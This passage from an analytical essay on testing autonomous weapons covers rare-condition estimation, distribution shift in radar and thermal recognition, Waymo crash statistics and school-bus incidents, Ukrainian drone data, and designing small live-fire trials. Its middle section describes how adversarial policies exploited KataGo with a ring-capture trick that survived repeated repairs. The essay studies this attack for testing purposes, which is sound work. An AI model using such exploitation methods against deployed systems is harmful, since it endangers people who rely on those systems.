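The reason is that 30 of the 200 flights met a kind of condition that appeared on none of the other 199. Each of those 30 would have surprised a team that had seen only the other flights, so surprises happen on about 15% of flights. This estimate is fairly accurate even for a small sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is at most 0.618/n, which for 200 flights means a typical error of at most about 5.6 percentage points.

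Software testers use the same calculation. *STADS* (2018) treats each new behaviour that a test input triggers in a program as a new species, and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal another. If no input has yet exposed an error, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018).

If all 200 of the drone's test flights went well, the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than 1.5%, including failures in conditions that the team never saw. The bound covers those conditions because, taken together, they are as likely to come up in use as they were in the test. The 15% measures how much of the profile has no test record of its own, and it adds to the bound rather than replacing it. That share becomes important once the frequencies change, because any of the conditions in it may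 become more common.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the conditions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied a related measure to recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. A drone team that counts "launcher under a net" as one kind will estimate that far less remains unseen than a team that separates the nets by colour, snow cover and angle of the sun. Neither team can know in advance which of these differences matter to the camera software. A crane truck that the testers had logged as "lorry" would not count as new.

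Even with a stable profile, the set of unseen conditions can shrink very slowly. Suppose 1,000 rare conditions each occur on 1 flight in 10,000, so about a tenth of all flights include one. After 10,000 test flights, the team will still have missed about 370 of them, and about 1 flight in 27 will include a new one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if dangerous events on the road have such a long tail, finding enough of them before deployment may cost more than any developer can afford.

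All of this assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution, a condition that *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) states explicitly for its version of the estimator. Weapons trials often violate this condition. If a test plan schedules twenty conditions ten times each, none of them appears only once, so the formula returns zero regardless of what the weapon would encounter on the battlefield.

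Even if a team sampled flights at random, its estimate no longer applies when the drone's operating conditions change. If the army moves the drone from farmland to a port, almost every flight may encounter cranes, containers and water glare that nobody logged. The estimated chance of meeting an unlogged condition is still 15%, because it uses only the flights over farmland. An enemy can also create a new condition on purpose by inventing a decoy, and flights made before the decoy existed provide no information about it.

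### Recognition scores in new surroundings

Developers train camera software like the drone's on labelled images and usually test it on others set aside at random from the same collection, so the test score measures performance on images of the same sort. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a learned system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone that learned to recognise coastlines from one collection of aerial photographs and then flies over coastlines that look different.

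Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, examined how far test scores can mislead in a task close to the military one. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images of the ground in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle-recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks identify the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time. Shaya blanked out the central square of each image, which contained the vehicle, then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, because differences in the surrounding ground revealed which vehicle had been there. Other researchers had pointed out this weakness of MSTAR as early as 2004.

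ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, was meant to be harder. Shaya repeated the experiment on it, first splitting the images at random and then keeping whole scenes out of training.

| Accuracy of the same type of network | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
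| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the last experiment, the network learned from images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% on vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Showing it only the vehicle raised the second score to 30.8%, so the background, which had previously helped the network, was now lowering its score.

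Viewing angle had a similar effect. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya found that spreading a fixed number of training images over more angles did not help.

Adding training images for only some vehicle types could make the network worse at recognising the rest. At a 45-degree gap between training and test angles, the network recognised vehicles 22.4% of the time when no type had training images from the test angle. When most types had such images, accuracy on the few that did not fell to 9.0%, and the network mislabelled most of their images as types it had seen from that angle. An army that updates its image library with enemy vehicles but not local farm trucks might likewise find that its system mistakes the trucks for enemy vehicles.

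These percentages do not predict how accurate a weapon would be. Telling 40 models of car, bus and truck apart is harder than telling a rocket launcher from a farm truck, and a network that confuses two makes of van may still do the military job. The gap between 96.8% and 22.8% is still a warning, because a tester who had only the first number would have had no reason to expect the second.

Detectors that use heat cameras have similar problems. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained several versions of a standard detector to find drones in thermal video, using three public datasets. The choice of training data affected performance more than the detector's size or generation did. Even the best combination of detector and training data missed more than 40% of the drones. Misses were more frequent when the drone was very small, in front of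 a cluttered city, or about as warm as the background. Some thermal datasets also have timestamps or aiming marks printed on the images, and Lenhard and colleagues warn that a detector may learn to rely on them.

Some conditions are missing from test sets simply because nobody recorded them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that every sequence in a large drone-detection benchmark, including those shot at night, was recorded in clear weather, so a high score on it is no evidence of how well a detector works in fog. Testers also cannot use one kind of degraded image to represent all the others. *RSPDBench* (2026) compared pretrained vision models on satellite images with various defects. The models that ranked highest when images were blurred or noisy tended to rank low when the brightness scale was wrong.

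### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two copies of a recognition program can score equally well on a test and still behave differently in conditions the test didn't cover. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random numbers that set their starting point. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, averaged 75.9% and varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. The team then stress-tested the classifiers on photographs altered to imitate faults such as blur and poor contrast, and on pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions.

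On heavily pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7%, and the variation between classifiers grew more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. The small differences in ordinary test scores did not reliably predict which classifiers would perform best. On the pictures of objects in unusual positions, two classifiers from the group gave different answers about 51% of the time, compared with 25% for the same types of object in the ordinary test.

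D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but handle new conditions differently. Developers cannot use the test to choose between these models, so which one they get depends on chance. For example, ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina performed similarly on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on images from a fifth type.

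In the pixelation test, however, all the classifiers lost more than 50 points, and the differences between them were small by comparison. Underspecification matters most when developers retrain a weapon that has already performed well in the field. The new version may get the same test score as the old one but behave differently in smoke or snow.

### When better scores do carry over

There is substantial evidence, however, that a model's score on familiar data can predict its score on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many designs and sizes, and measured each on familiar data and on data from a different source. On many pairs of datasets, the two scores rose together, almost in a straight line when plotted on a suitably stretched scale. In one task, the researchers trained models to classify satellite images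 from 2002 to 2013, then scored them on images from 2016 to 2018, using the region of the world where each model did worst. Across 162 models, the familiar score accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the unfamiliar one.

This is consistent with the underspecification study because Miller and colleagues compared models with widely different scores, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost identical ones. A model that scores 90% will probably do better in fog than one that scores 60%, but if two models both score 76%, their scores can't be used to predict which will do better.

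The underspecification study also contains evidence that larger models cope better with unusual images. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger type of classifier that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images. It scored 86.2% on the ordinary test. On pixelated photographs it scored 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller type, and on objects in unusual positions it scored 52.0%, compared with 25.9%.

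For a military buyer, these results justify choosing the candidate with the clearly higher test score. They also help with rare conditions. If a team has measured a dozen older models on launchers under snow, it can plot those scores against the models' ordinary test scores and use the line to predict how a new model will do in snow. For many kinds of shift, test scores do bear on performance in the field, although critics of laboratory testing sometimes write as though they didn't.

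But although a buyer can use the line to predict which model will do better, that model may still not do well enough. Accuracy usually falls for every model, by an amount that differs from one shift to another. Nobody can draw the line for a novel condition, because plotting it requires data from that condition. In some cases the results don't follow a line at all. When Miller and colleagues tested models on slides of breast tissue from a hospital outside the training data, models that scored 95% on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

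*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a partial substitute for labelled data. When models' accuracy in new conditions has a linear relationship to their accuracy in familiar ones, the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other follows nearly the same line. When accuracy is erratic, agreement is erratic too. Measuring agreement requires only unlabelled images. An army that reached a new front could therefore fly unarmed drones over it, run several models on the images, and estimate within days how accurate its software would be there. This would not help with a condition that first appears during an attack.

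Larger networks and broader training help less when the shift is closer to real-world conditions. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining on other images raised a small network's accuracy from 62% to 82% on artificial shifts, but only from 54% to 62% on real-world datasets. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background more than the network pretrained on ordinary photographs did, and scored 16.8% on the new scenes. Shaya used only one training recipe for SARATR-X, and the official benchmark ranks the two types of network in the opposite order, but neither type scored above 23% in either comparison.

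### Opponents who search for failures

The datasets in these experiments changed for ordinary reasons, such as a new season or a different camera, and nobody chose the images to defeat the models. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) deliberately set out to defeat a model. They trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo would respond to any position.

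The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It was not a strong player and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of each game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A weapon designed to break off when its confidence drops would get little or no warning from such a signal.

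KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the weakness. Ordinary games were a poor sample for finding it because players who are trying to play well do not create such positions. More ordinary games would have tightened the bound on KataGo's failure rate against ordinary opponents without revealing the weakness.

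Two repairs to KataGo each stopped a known attack, but further training of attackers produced another that worked. An earlier attacker had won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too soon. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. They then trained a new attacker against that version, and it found the ring trick. KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. By May 2023 the original ring attacker won none of 50 games against the latest version, but after further training the attacker won 47% of 400 games with a slight variation of the trick.

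Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- KataGo's developers continued to add known attacks to its training. A new ring attacker still won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needs to for superhuman play.
- The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender got the better of every attacker from earlier rounds, but a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing effort, won 81% of its games at a moderate search setting.
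- They replaced the type of neural network inside the program with a different one. The ring trick worked on that too.

The variations of the trick look much alike to a human player, and a beginner can learn to avoid them all. The defended programs learned to resist the versions they had encountered but remained vulnerable to similar ones. A tester who repeated the previous year's attack after each repair would have recorded nearly perfect results.

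Some differences between Go and combat make attacks easier in Go, while others make them harder. The attacking program could query KataGo without limit, whereas an enemy would first have to capture a drone and get its software running. The program also won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other Go programs that it had never trained on. Yet one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Soldiers can gather similar records by observing which of their vehicles survive. A Go program is also easier to defend than a weapon, because the rules never change and an attacker can only place a stone or pass.

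The defences made new attacks harder to find, and the attacks succeeded less often when KataGo searched deeply. A military could measure this difficulty by giving a copy of the weapon to a team playing the enemy and recording how long the team needs to find a reliable way to defeat it. If a trick takes six months to find and the developers can repair the software in two weeks, the weapon may be useful for most of a war, although each repaired version would raise the same testing problem. This time is a better measure than a failure rate when the opponent is intelligent, but it depends on the team's skill and equipment.

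## What driverless-car mileage has shown

Driverless taxis are an easier case than weapons for judging what field experience can prove, because no opponent is searching for their weaknesses. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched human drivers. Google's cars had logged only 1.3 million miles at the time. Google's project later became Waymo, which had counted 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. At about four million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July.

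### Injuries and airbags

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. Its own crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, requires of every operator. The human data come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

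| Crashes, to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo publishes the reductions in crashes and the number of crashes avoided, and the two counts are calculated from those figures. The intervals here come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human crash rate as known, so they don't account for any error in that benchmark.

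All three differences are statistically significant. So are the injury reductions for each of the nine crash types that Waymo lists, which range from 48% for rear-end crashes to 97% for single-vehicle crashes. For airbag crashes, the reductions are not statistically significant for two types, head-on collisions (9 against an expected 13) and secondary crashes (19 against an expected 30).

Earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers gave similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that they found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles. The estimated reduction in injury crashes has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

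The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using a different method. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 977 incidents that operators had reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They counted 64 crashes that met this test and involved a driverless Waymo in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

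After fifty million miles, the cars could still have been hitting cyclists much less often than human drivers did, or more than three times as often. Only three of the 64 crashes involved a cyclist, so the estimated ratio of the cars' rate to the human rate was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo now reports 9 cyclist crashes, compared with 65 expected of human drivers, using more miles and a broader definition of an injury crash.

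### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to expect a statistically significant result. The 275-million-mile target no longer applies, because Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to a report on a Tucson news site, *Data* (2026). The crash counts even if Waymo was not to blame, because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. The target rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

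Those figures use the national death rate for 2013, which is a poor match for city streets. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet could claim a lower rate at 95% confidence if it had one fatal crash over that distance, but not quite if it had two. Waymo's category for serious injuries includes deaths and contains only three crashes, so whether Waymo can claim a lower rate depends on one or two crashes.

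At its present pace, Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock require to prove a 20% improvement. But if the fleet's true death rate were a fifth of the 2013 national rate, it would have about an 87% chance of two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles, which would be enough to show that its rate was lower than the national rate. Waymo could reach that distance around the end of 2027.

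Even then, the result would describe an average over many versions of the software. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for each comparison. Most of those miles would not count towards a claim about the version now on the road under Littlewood's rule of starting again after each change. Waymo uses the mileage to check its safety process after release and uses separate tests to decide whether a new version is ready.

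### Disputes over the comparison

Estimates of the human crash rate used as a benchmark differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Teoh and colleagues' figure covers an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the busy streets where its taxis drive.

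The choice of benchmark changes the size of the advantage. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, and the IIHS rates give 76%. Comparing Waymo's own crash rate with the lower IIHS benchmark would give 47%, but that comparison is unfair because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries, while the benchmark may omit those that police never heard about. Waymo's cars look safer than human drivers in all three comparisons, but a fleet with only a 20% advantage could have looked safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark.

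Waymo's benchmark also changes over time. Waymo put the San Francisco human rate at 7.25 in the March 2026 edition of its figures and at 6.71 three months later.

Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, since some drivers are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Part of the advantage might also come from Waymo's newer vehicles, but insurance data suggest that this effect is small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

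Empty cars also lower the number of injuries. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. However, airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo has passengers, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

The results also apply only to certain roads. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. In the IIHS study, the cars' crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on two crashes.

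Waymo's involvement in the research is a reasonable concern, since its staff wrote the main journal papers and it supplies the mileage. But federal rules require it to report crashes, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis. Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo's mileage, because no other operator publishes enough for the comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* needs no mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with those of the mileage studies, but they don't include crash rates. None of this evidence applies to other companies. Cruise, a rival, ended its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

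### Failures that appeared late

By September 2025 the fleet had driven more than 127 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The next month NHTSA opened an investigation into how the cars behaved around school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, a condition that is rare but not novel.

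Video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. In Austin, bus cameras recorded at least 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and early December. Typically the car slowed or stopped, then drove past. In one case it drove on while a student was still crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said none of the incidents involved a collision.

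Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November and filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles on 10 December. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the violations continued and that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January. In one incident on 12 January, the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings by federal accident investigators reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

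In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix was complete. NHTSA has not published a conclusion. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

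Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed this fault, because they cover only collisions. The company says its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers, which may be true. If at least a thousand of those weekly encounters involve a bus with its signals on, three weeks without a violation would be enough to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. A large fleet can therefore test a repair quickly once somebody has noticed the fault and started counting the right events.

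On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request for confirmation. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, which made the problem obvious to people nearby. Waymo suspended the service and then updated the software to take account of power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark signals more decisively.

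One car at one broken traffic light would probably have received a quick answer. The fault appeared only when hundreds of cars needed the same help at once, so it was a common-mode failure that miles driven on ordinary days could not reveal.

Waymo found another problem when it moved onto faster roads. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars drive around construction sites. In Phoenix, at least, it did this even though federal data showed no Waymo crashes connected with freeway construction.

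### From taxis to weapons

Waymo collected its evidence on the streets where it carries passengers, and it increased its mileage gradually. Its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Early mistakes could therefore affect only a few people, and most mistakes do little damage even now. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo reports, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. A car that cannot interpret a situation can usually stop and request help, although the power cut and the school bus incidents show that neither response always works.

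Peacetime would provide much less evidence about the imaginary drone. Suppose an army owns 1,000 of them and flies each one ten times a year in training. If none of the 10,000 flights ends with an attack on the wrong target, the rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000. But that bound applies to flights on training ranges, which give the drone almost no exposure to the conditions of war. Soldiers know the layout, few civilians drive past, and nearby airports and phone networks limit the use of jammers.

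Faults in the drone are also harder to correct. Waymo's engineers could work on the school-bus fault for months while the buses kept stopping at the same places with the same lights, and no one was trying to confuse the cars. An enemy who found a similar weakness in the drone would not give its makers that long. A drone that has begun its dive also has no safe way to stop, as a taxi does when it pulls over.

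Supporters of fielding autonomous weapons early can still draw on the argument for driverless taxis. Waymo cites RAND Corporation modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Delaying a useful weapon also leads to soldiers' deaths. But the argument for taxis depends on good evidence that the cars are already better than human drivers, and on regulators and bystanders who will notice when they aren't.

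### Field data from Ukraine

War can supply the exposure that peacetime training lacks. In Ukraine, both sides fly far more drones than any test range could, against jammers and decoys that keep changing. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. Waymo's entire driverless record comes to about 18 million hours, assuming an average speed of 15 miles an hour. The Ukrainian archive was about a ninth of that size, which is still large enough for a serious comparison.

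Such experience is ample for testing some claims. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A few dozen flights with autonomous navigation and a few dozen without it would be enough to detect a difference that large. A commander choosing between the two kinds of drone would be right to give combat results more weight than a clean record on a test range.

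The published figures are much less informative about attacks on the wrong target. They omit the number of flights, the conditions and any confidence interval. Human pilots fly most of the drones, and where software steers the final approach, a person has usually chosen the target. A long record of such flights shows how well the software follows a vehicle, but not how often it would pick a farm truck if it chose the target itself.

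Mistakes are also harder to count with weapons than with driverless cars. An attack drone destroys its own camera when it strikes, often behind enemy lines where nobody can inspect what it hit. If the crew believes it destroyed a launcher, the archive may record a success even when the target was a decoy or a truck. Police, insurers, passengers and bus camera footage can all contradict Waymo's account.

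Armies may keep better records than they publish. An army that logged every flight, including those that returned no video, and checked each target independently could learn a lot quickly. At 100 autonomous flights a day, a month without a wrong-target attack would support a claim that such attacks happen on at most 1 in 1,000 flights, provided that the flights were independent and neither the software nor the enemy's methods changed. Supporting a claim of at most 1 in 100,000 would take more than eight years without such an attack, and both sides would have replaced their equipment many times by then.

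## What live weapons trials can show

On a test range, an army can choose the conditions of every flight and inspect whatever the drone hits, which it can rarely do in combat. But each attack destroys a drone, and target vehicles, instruments and range time cost money too. These costs can limit a live trial to a few dozen flights or fewer, so testers have to plan carefully what they want to learn.

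### Choosing the conditions

Testers first choose the quantity they will measure, called the response, and the factors that may affect it. They then pick a few values, called levels, for each factor. For the imaginary drone, the response might be the miss distance between the launcher and the point of impact. The factors might be light (noon or dusk), ground (open or wooded), jamming (off or on), wind (calm or strong) and search height (low or high).

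Five factors at two levels each give 2^5, or 32, combinations. If the team flies each combination once, 16 flights are at noon and 16 at dusk, and both groups contain the same mix of ground, jamming, wind and height. Any difference between their average miss distances must come from the light or from chance. The team can regroup the same 32 flights to compare the 16 jammed flights with the 16 unjammed ones, and do the same for each other factor. If it changed one factor at a time, equally precise comparisons would take 16 flights under standard conditions and 16 for each of the five changes, or 96 in total. It would also never fly against a jammer at dusk, so it could not discover that jamming does most harm when the drone's camera cannot see landmarks.

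A team that can make only 16 flights can test half of the combinations, chosen so that every pair of levels still appears equally often. Each comparison then has eight flights on each side. The team also can no longer tell some combined effects apart. If jamming at dusk seems to cause trouble, for example, the real cause could be a combined effect of ground, wind and height.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) has promoted such designed experiments. Its *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) describes, for example, how planners used them to spread the F-35 fighter's test flights over the conditions of each type of mission, and to compare it fairly with the older A-10 in supporting ground troops.

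### How many flights

The number of flights depends on the smallest difference that matters to the army. Call that difference δ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the response, a measure of how much it varies between flights in the same conditions. The number of flights needed at each level is about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.842) × σ / δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test 80% power to detect a difference of size δ. If miss distances vary by 2 metres and a 2-metre difference matters, n is about 16, so the 32-flight plan is just large enough. Detecting a 1-metre difference would take about 126 flights.

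If the testers record only whether the drone hit or missed, they learn much less from each flight. With 32 flights, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to about 45%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, they would need about 400 flights. Testers therefore prefer to measure distances and times where they can.

Small live trials cannot settle every question. An attack on the wrong target either happens on a flight or doesn't, and even if it happens on none of the 32 flights, the success-run formula still allows a rate of up to 8.9% at 95% confidence.

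That bound applies to the mix of conditions in the test, which a designed experiment deliberately makes different from the mix expected in use. Suppose the drone fails on 4 of the 16 jammed flights and on none of the others. Its failure rate over all 32 test flights is 12.5%, but in a war where 90% of flights meet jamming, the same results imply a rate of 22.5%. An analyst can make this correction only for factors that the team included in the test plan.

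### What a handful of shots can support

The budget often fixes the number of shots before anyone calculates statistical power. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany piloted fighters. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (U.S. Air Force, 2026), dated 15 July, announced that one of the two prototypes, the YFQ-44A, had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the other prototype had fired the same type of missile from its internal weapons bay.

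Live shots are also scarce in warship defence. The 2016 briefing describes a Navy computer model of ships defending themselves against cruise missiles, which analysts could check against only four live test events because of cost and safety restrictions. It also cites a requirement that the main systems of the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, have an 80% chance of completing a 30-day mission without a failure. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence would take 14 failure-free missions in a row.

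| Trials, if all succeed | Number | Highest failure rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missile firing by one prototype jet | 1 | 95% |
| Both prototypes' firings, counted together | 2 | 78% |
| Live ship-defence events | 4 | 53% |
| Imaginary drone's designed experiment | 32 | 8.9% |
| Thirty-day missions of the Littoral Combat Ship | 14 | 19% |

Counting the two jets' firings together overstates the evidence for each jet, because different companies built them. Both jets fired at digital targets, so neither firing tested whether the missile could hit a real aircraft. The Air Force says that a human operator will always decide whether to release a weapon, and that the jet then carries out the firing sequence on its own within limits set by the pilot. The July firing therefore provided evidence about the sequence and the data link, but none about how well software would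 choose a target.

The Air Force did not present either firing as proof of reliability. The July test followed flights with inert missiles and checks of the link between aircraft and weapon. Engineers used the test to compare their computer models with real data. A single shot can be very useful for this, because if the missile leaves the aircraft exactly as the model predicts, engineers have a reason to trust the model at nearby speeds and altitudes.

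Small trials are also good at exposing common faults. A fault that occurs on 1 flight in 5 has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten flights, while a fault that occurs on 1 flight in 1,000 has about a 1% chance. A commander can therefore learn from ten flights whether a new drone basically works.

Trials can also show that a weapon is not improving. The Navy's Remote Minehunting System was an uncrewed, partly submerged vehicle that towed a sonar to look for mines. After years of poor reliability, the Navy began a programme to improve it in fiscal year 2011. In the standard model of such programmes, the average time between failures grows in proportion to T^α, where T is total test time and α measures progress. DOT&E estimated α at 0.02, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.30. At 0.02, ten times as much testing would increase the time between failures by only 5%. Across the interval,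 the same increase in testing could produce anything from a fall of more than half to a doubling, so the data did not support a claim of progress. The programme was eventually cancelled.

### Smooth measurements and abrupt decisions

A designed experiment covers a small number of conditions, and analysts estimate the results in between. This works well when the results change gradually between conditions. Suppose the team measures the drone's average miss distance in attacks from 2, 6 and 10 kilometres, and knows from the physics of its steering that the average changes by at most half a metre per kilometre. Every distance between 2 and 10 kilometres is within 2 kilometres of a tested one, so its average miss distance is within a metre of a measured average.

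The analysts of the ship-defence model used this property to learn more from their four live events. They recorded how far away the ship first detected each missile, as well as whether it survived, and fitted the equation

detection range = β₀ + β₁ × (live or simulated) + β₂ × (type of missile) + β₃ × (both together) + error

Here β₁ measures the gap between live and simulated results, and β₃ measures how much that gap depends on the type of missile. Four distances contain much more information than four yes-or-no results. But the briefing notes that other methods would be better if more live data were available.

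A decision to attack does not change gradually in this way. If the drone attacks at a score of 0.80, a rise from 0.79 to 0.81 is enough to make it attack a truck. In learned software, the score can also change sharply between similar images. For example, glare might make the side rails of a farm truck look like a launch rail, but only when the sun is between 31 and 33 degrees above the horizon. A team that flies with the sun at 10, 30 and 50 degrees would see no wrong attacks, and a curve fitted to its results would predict none at 32 degrees.

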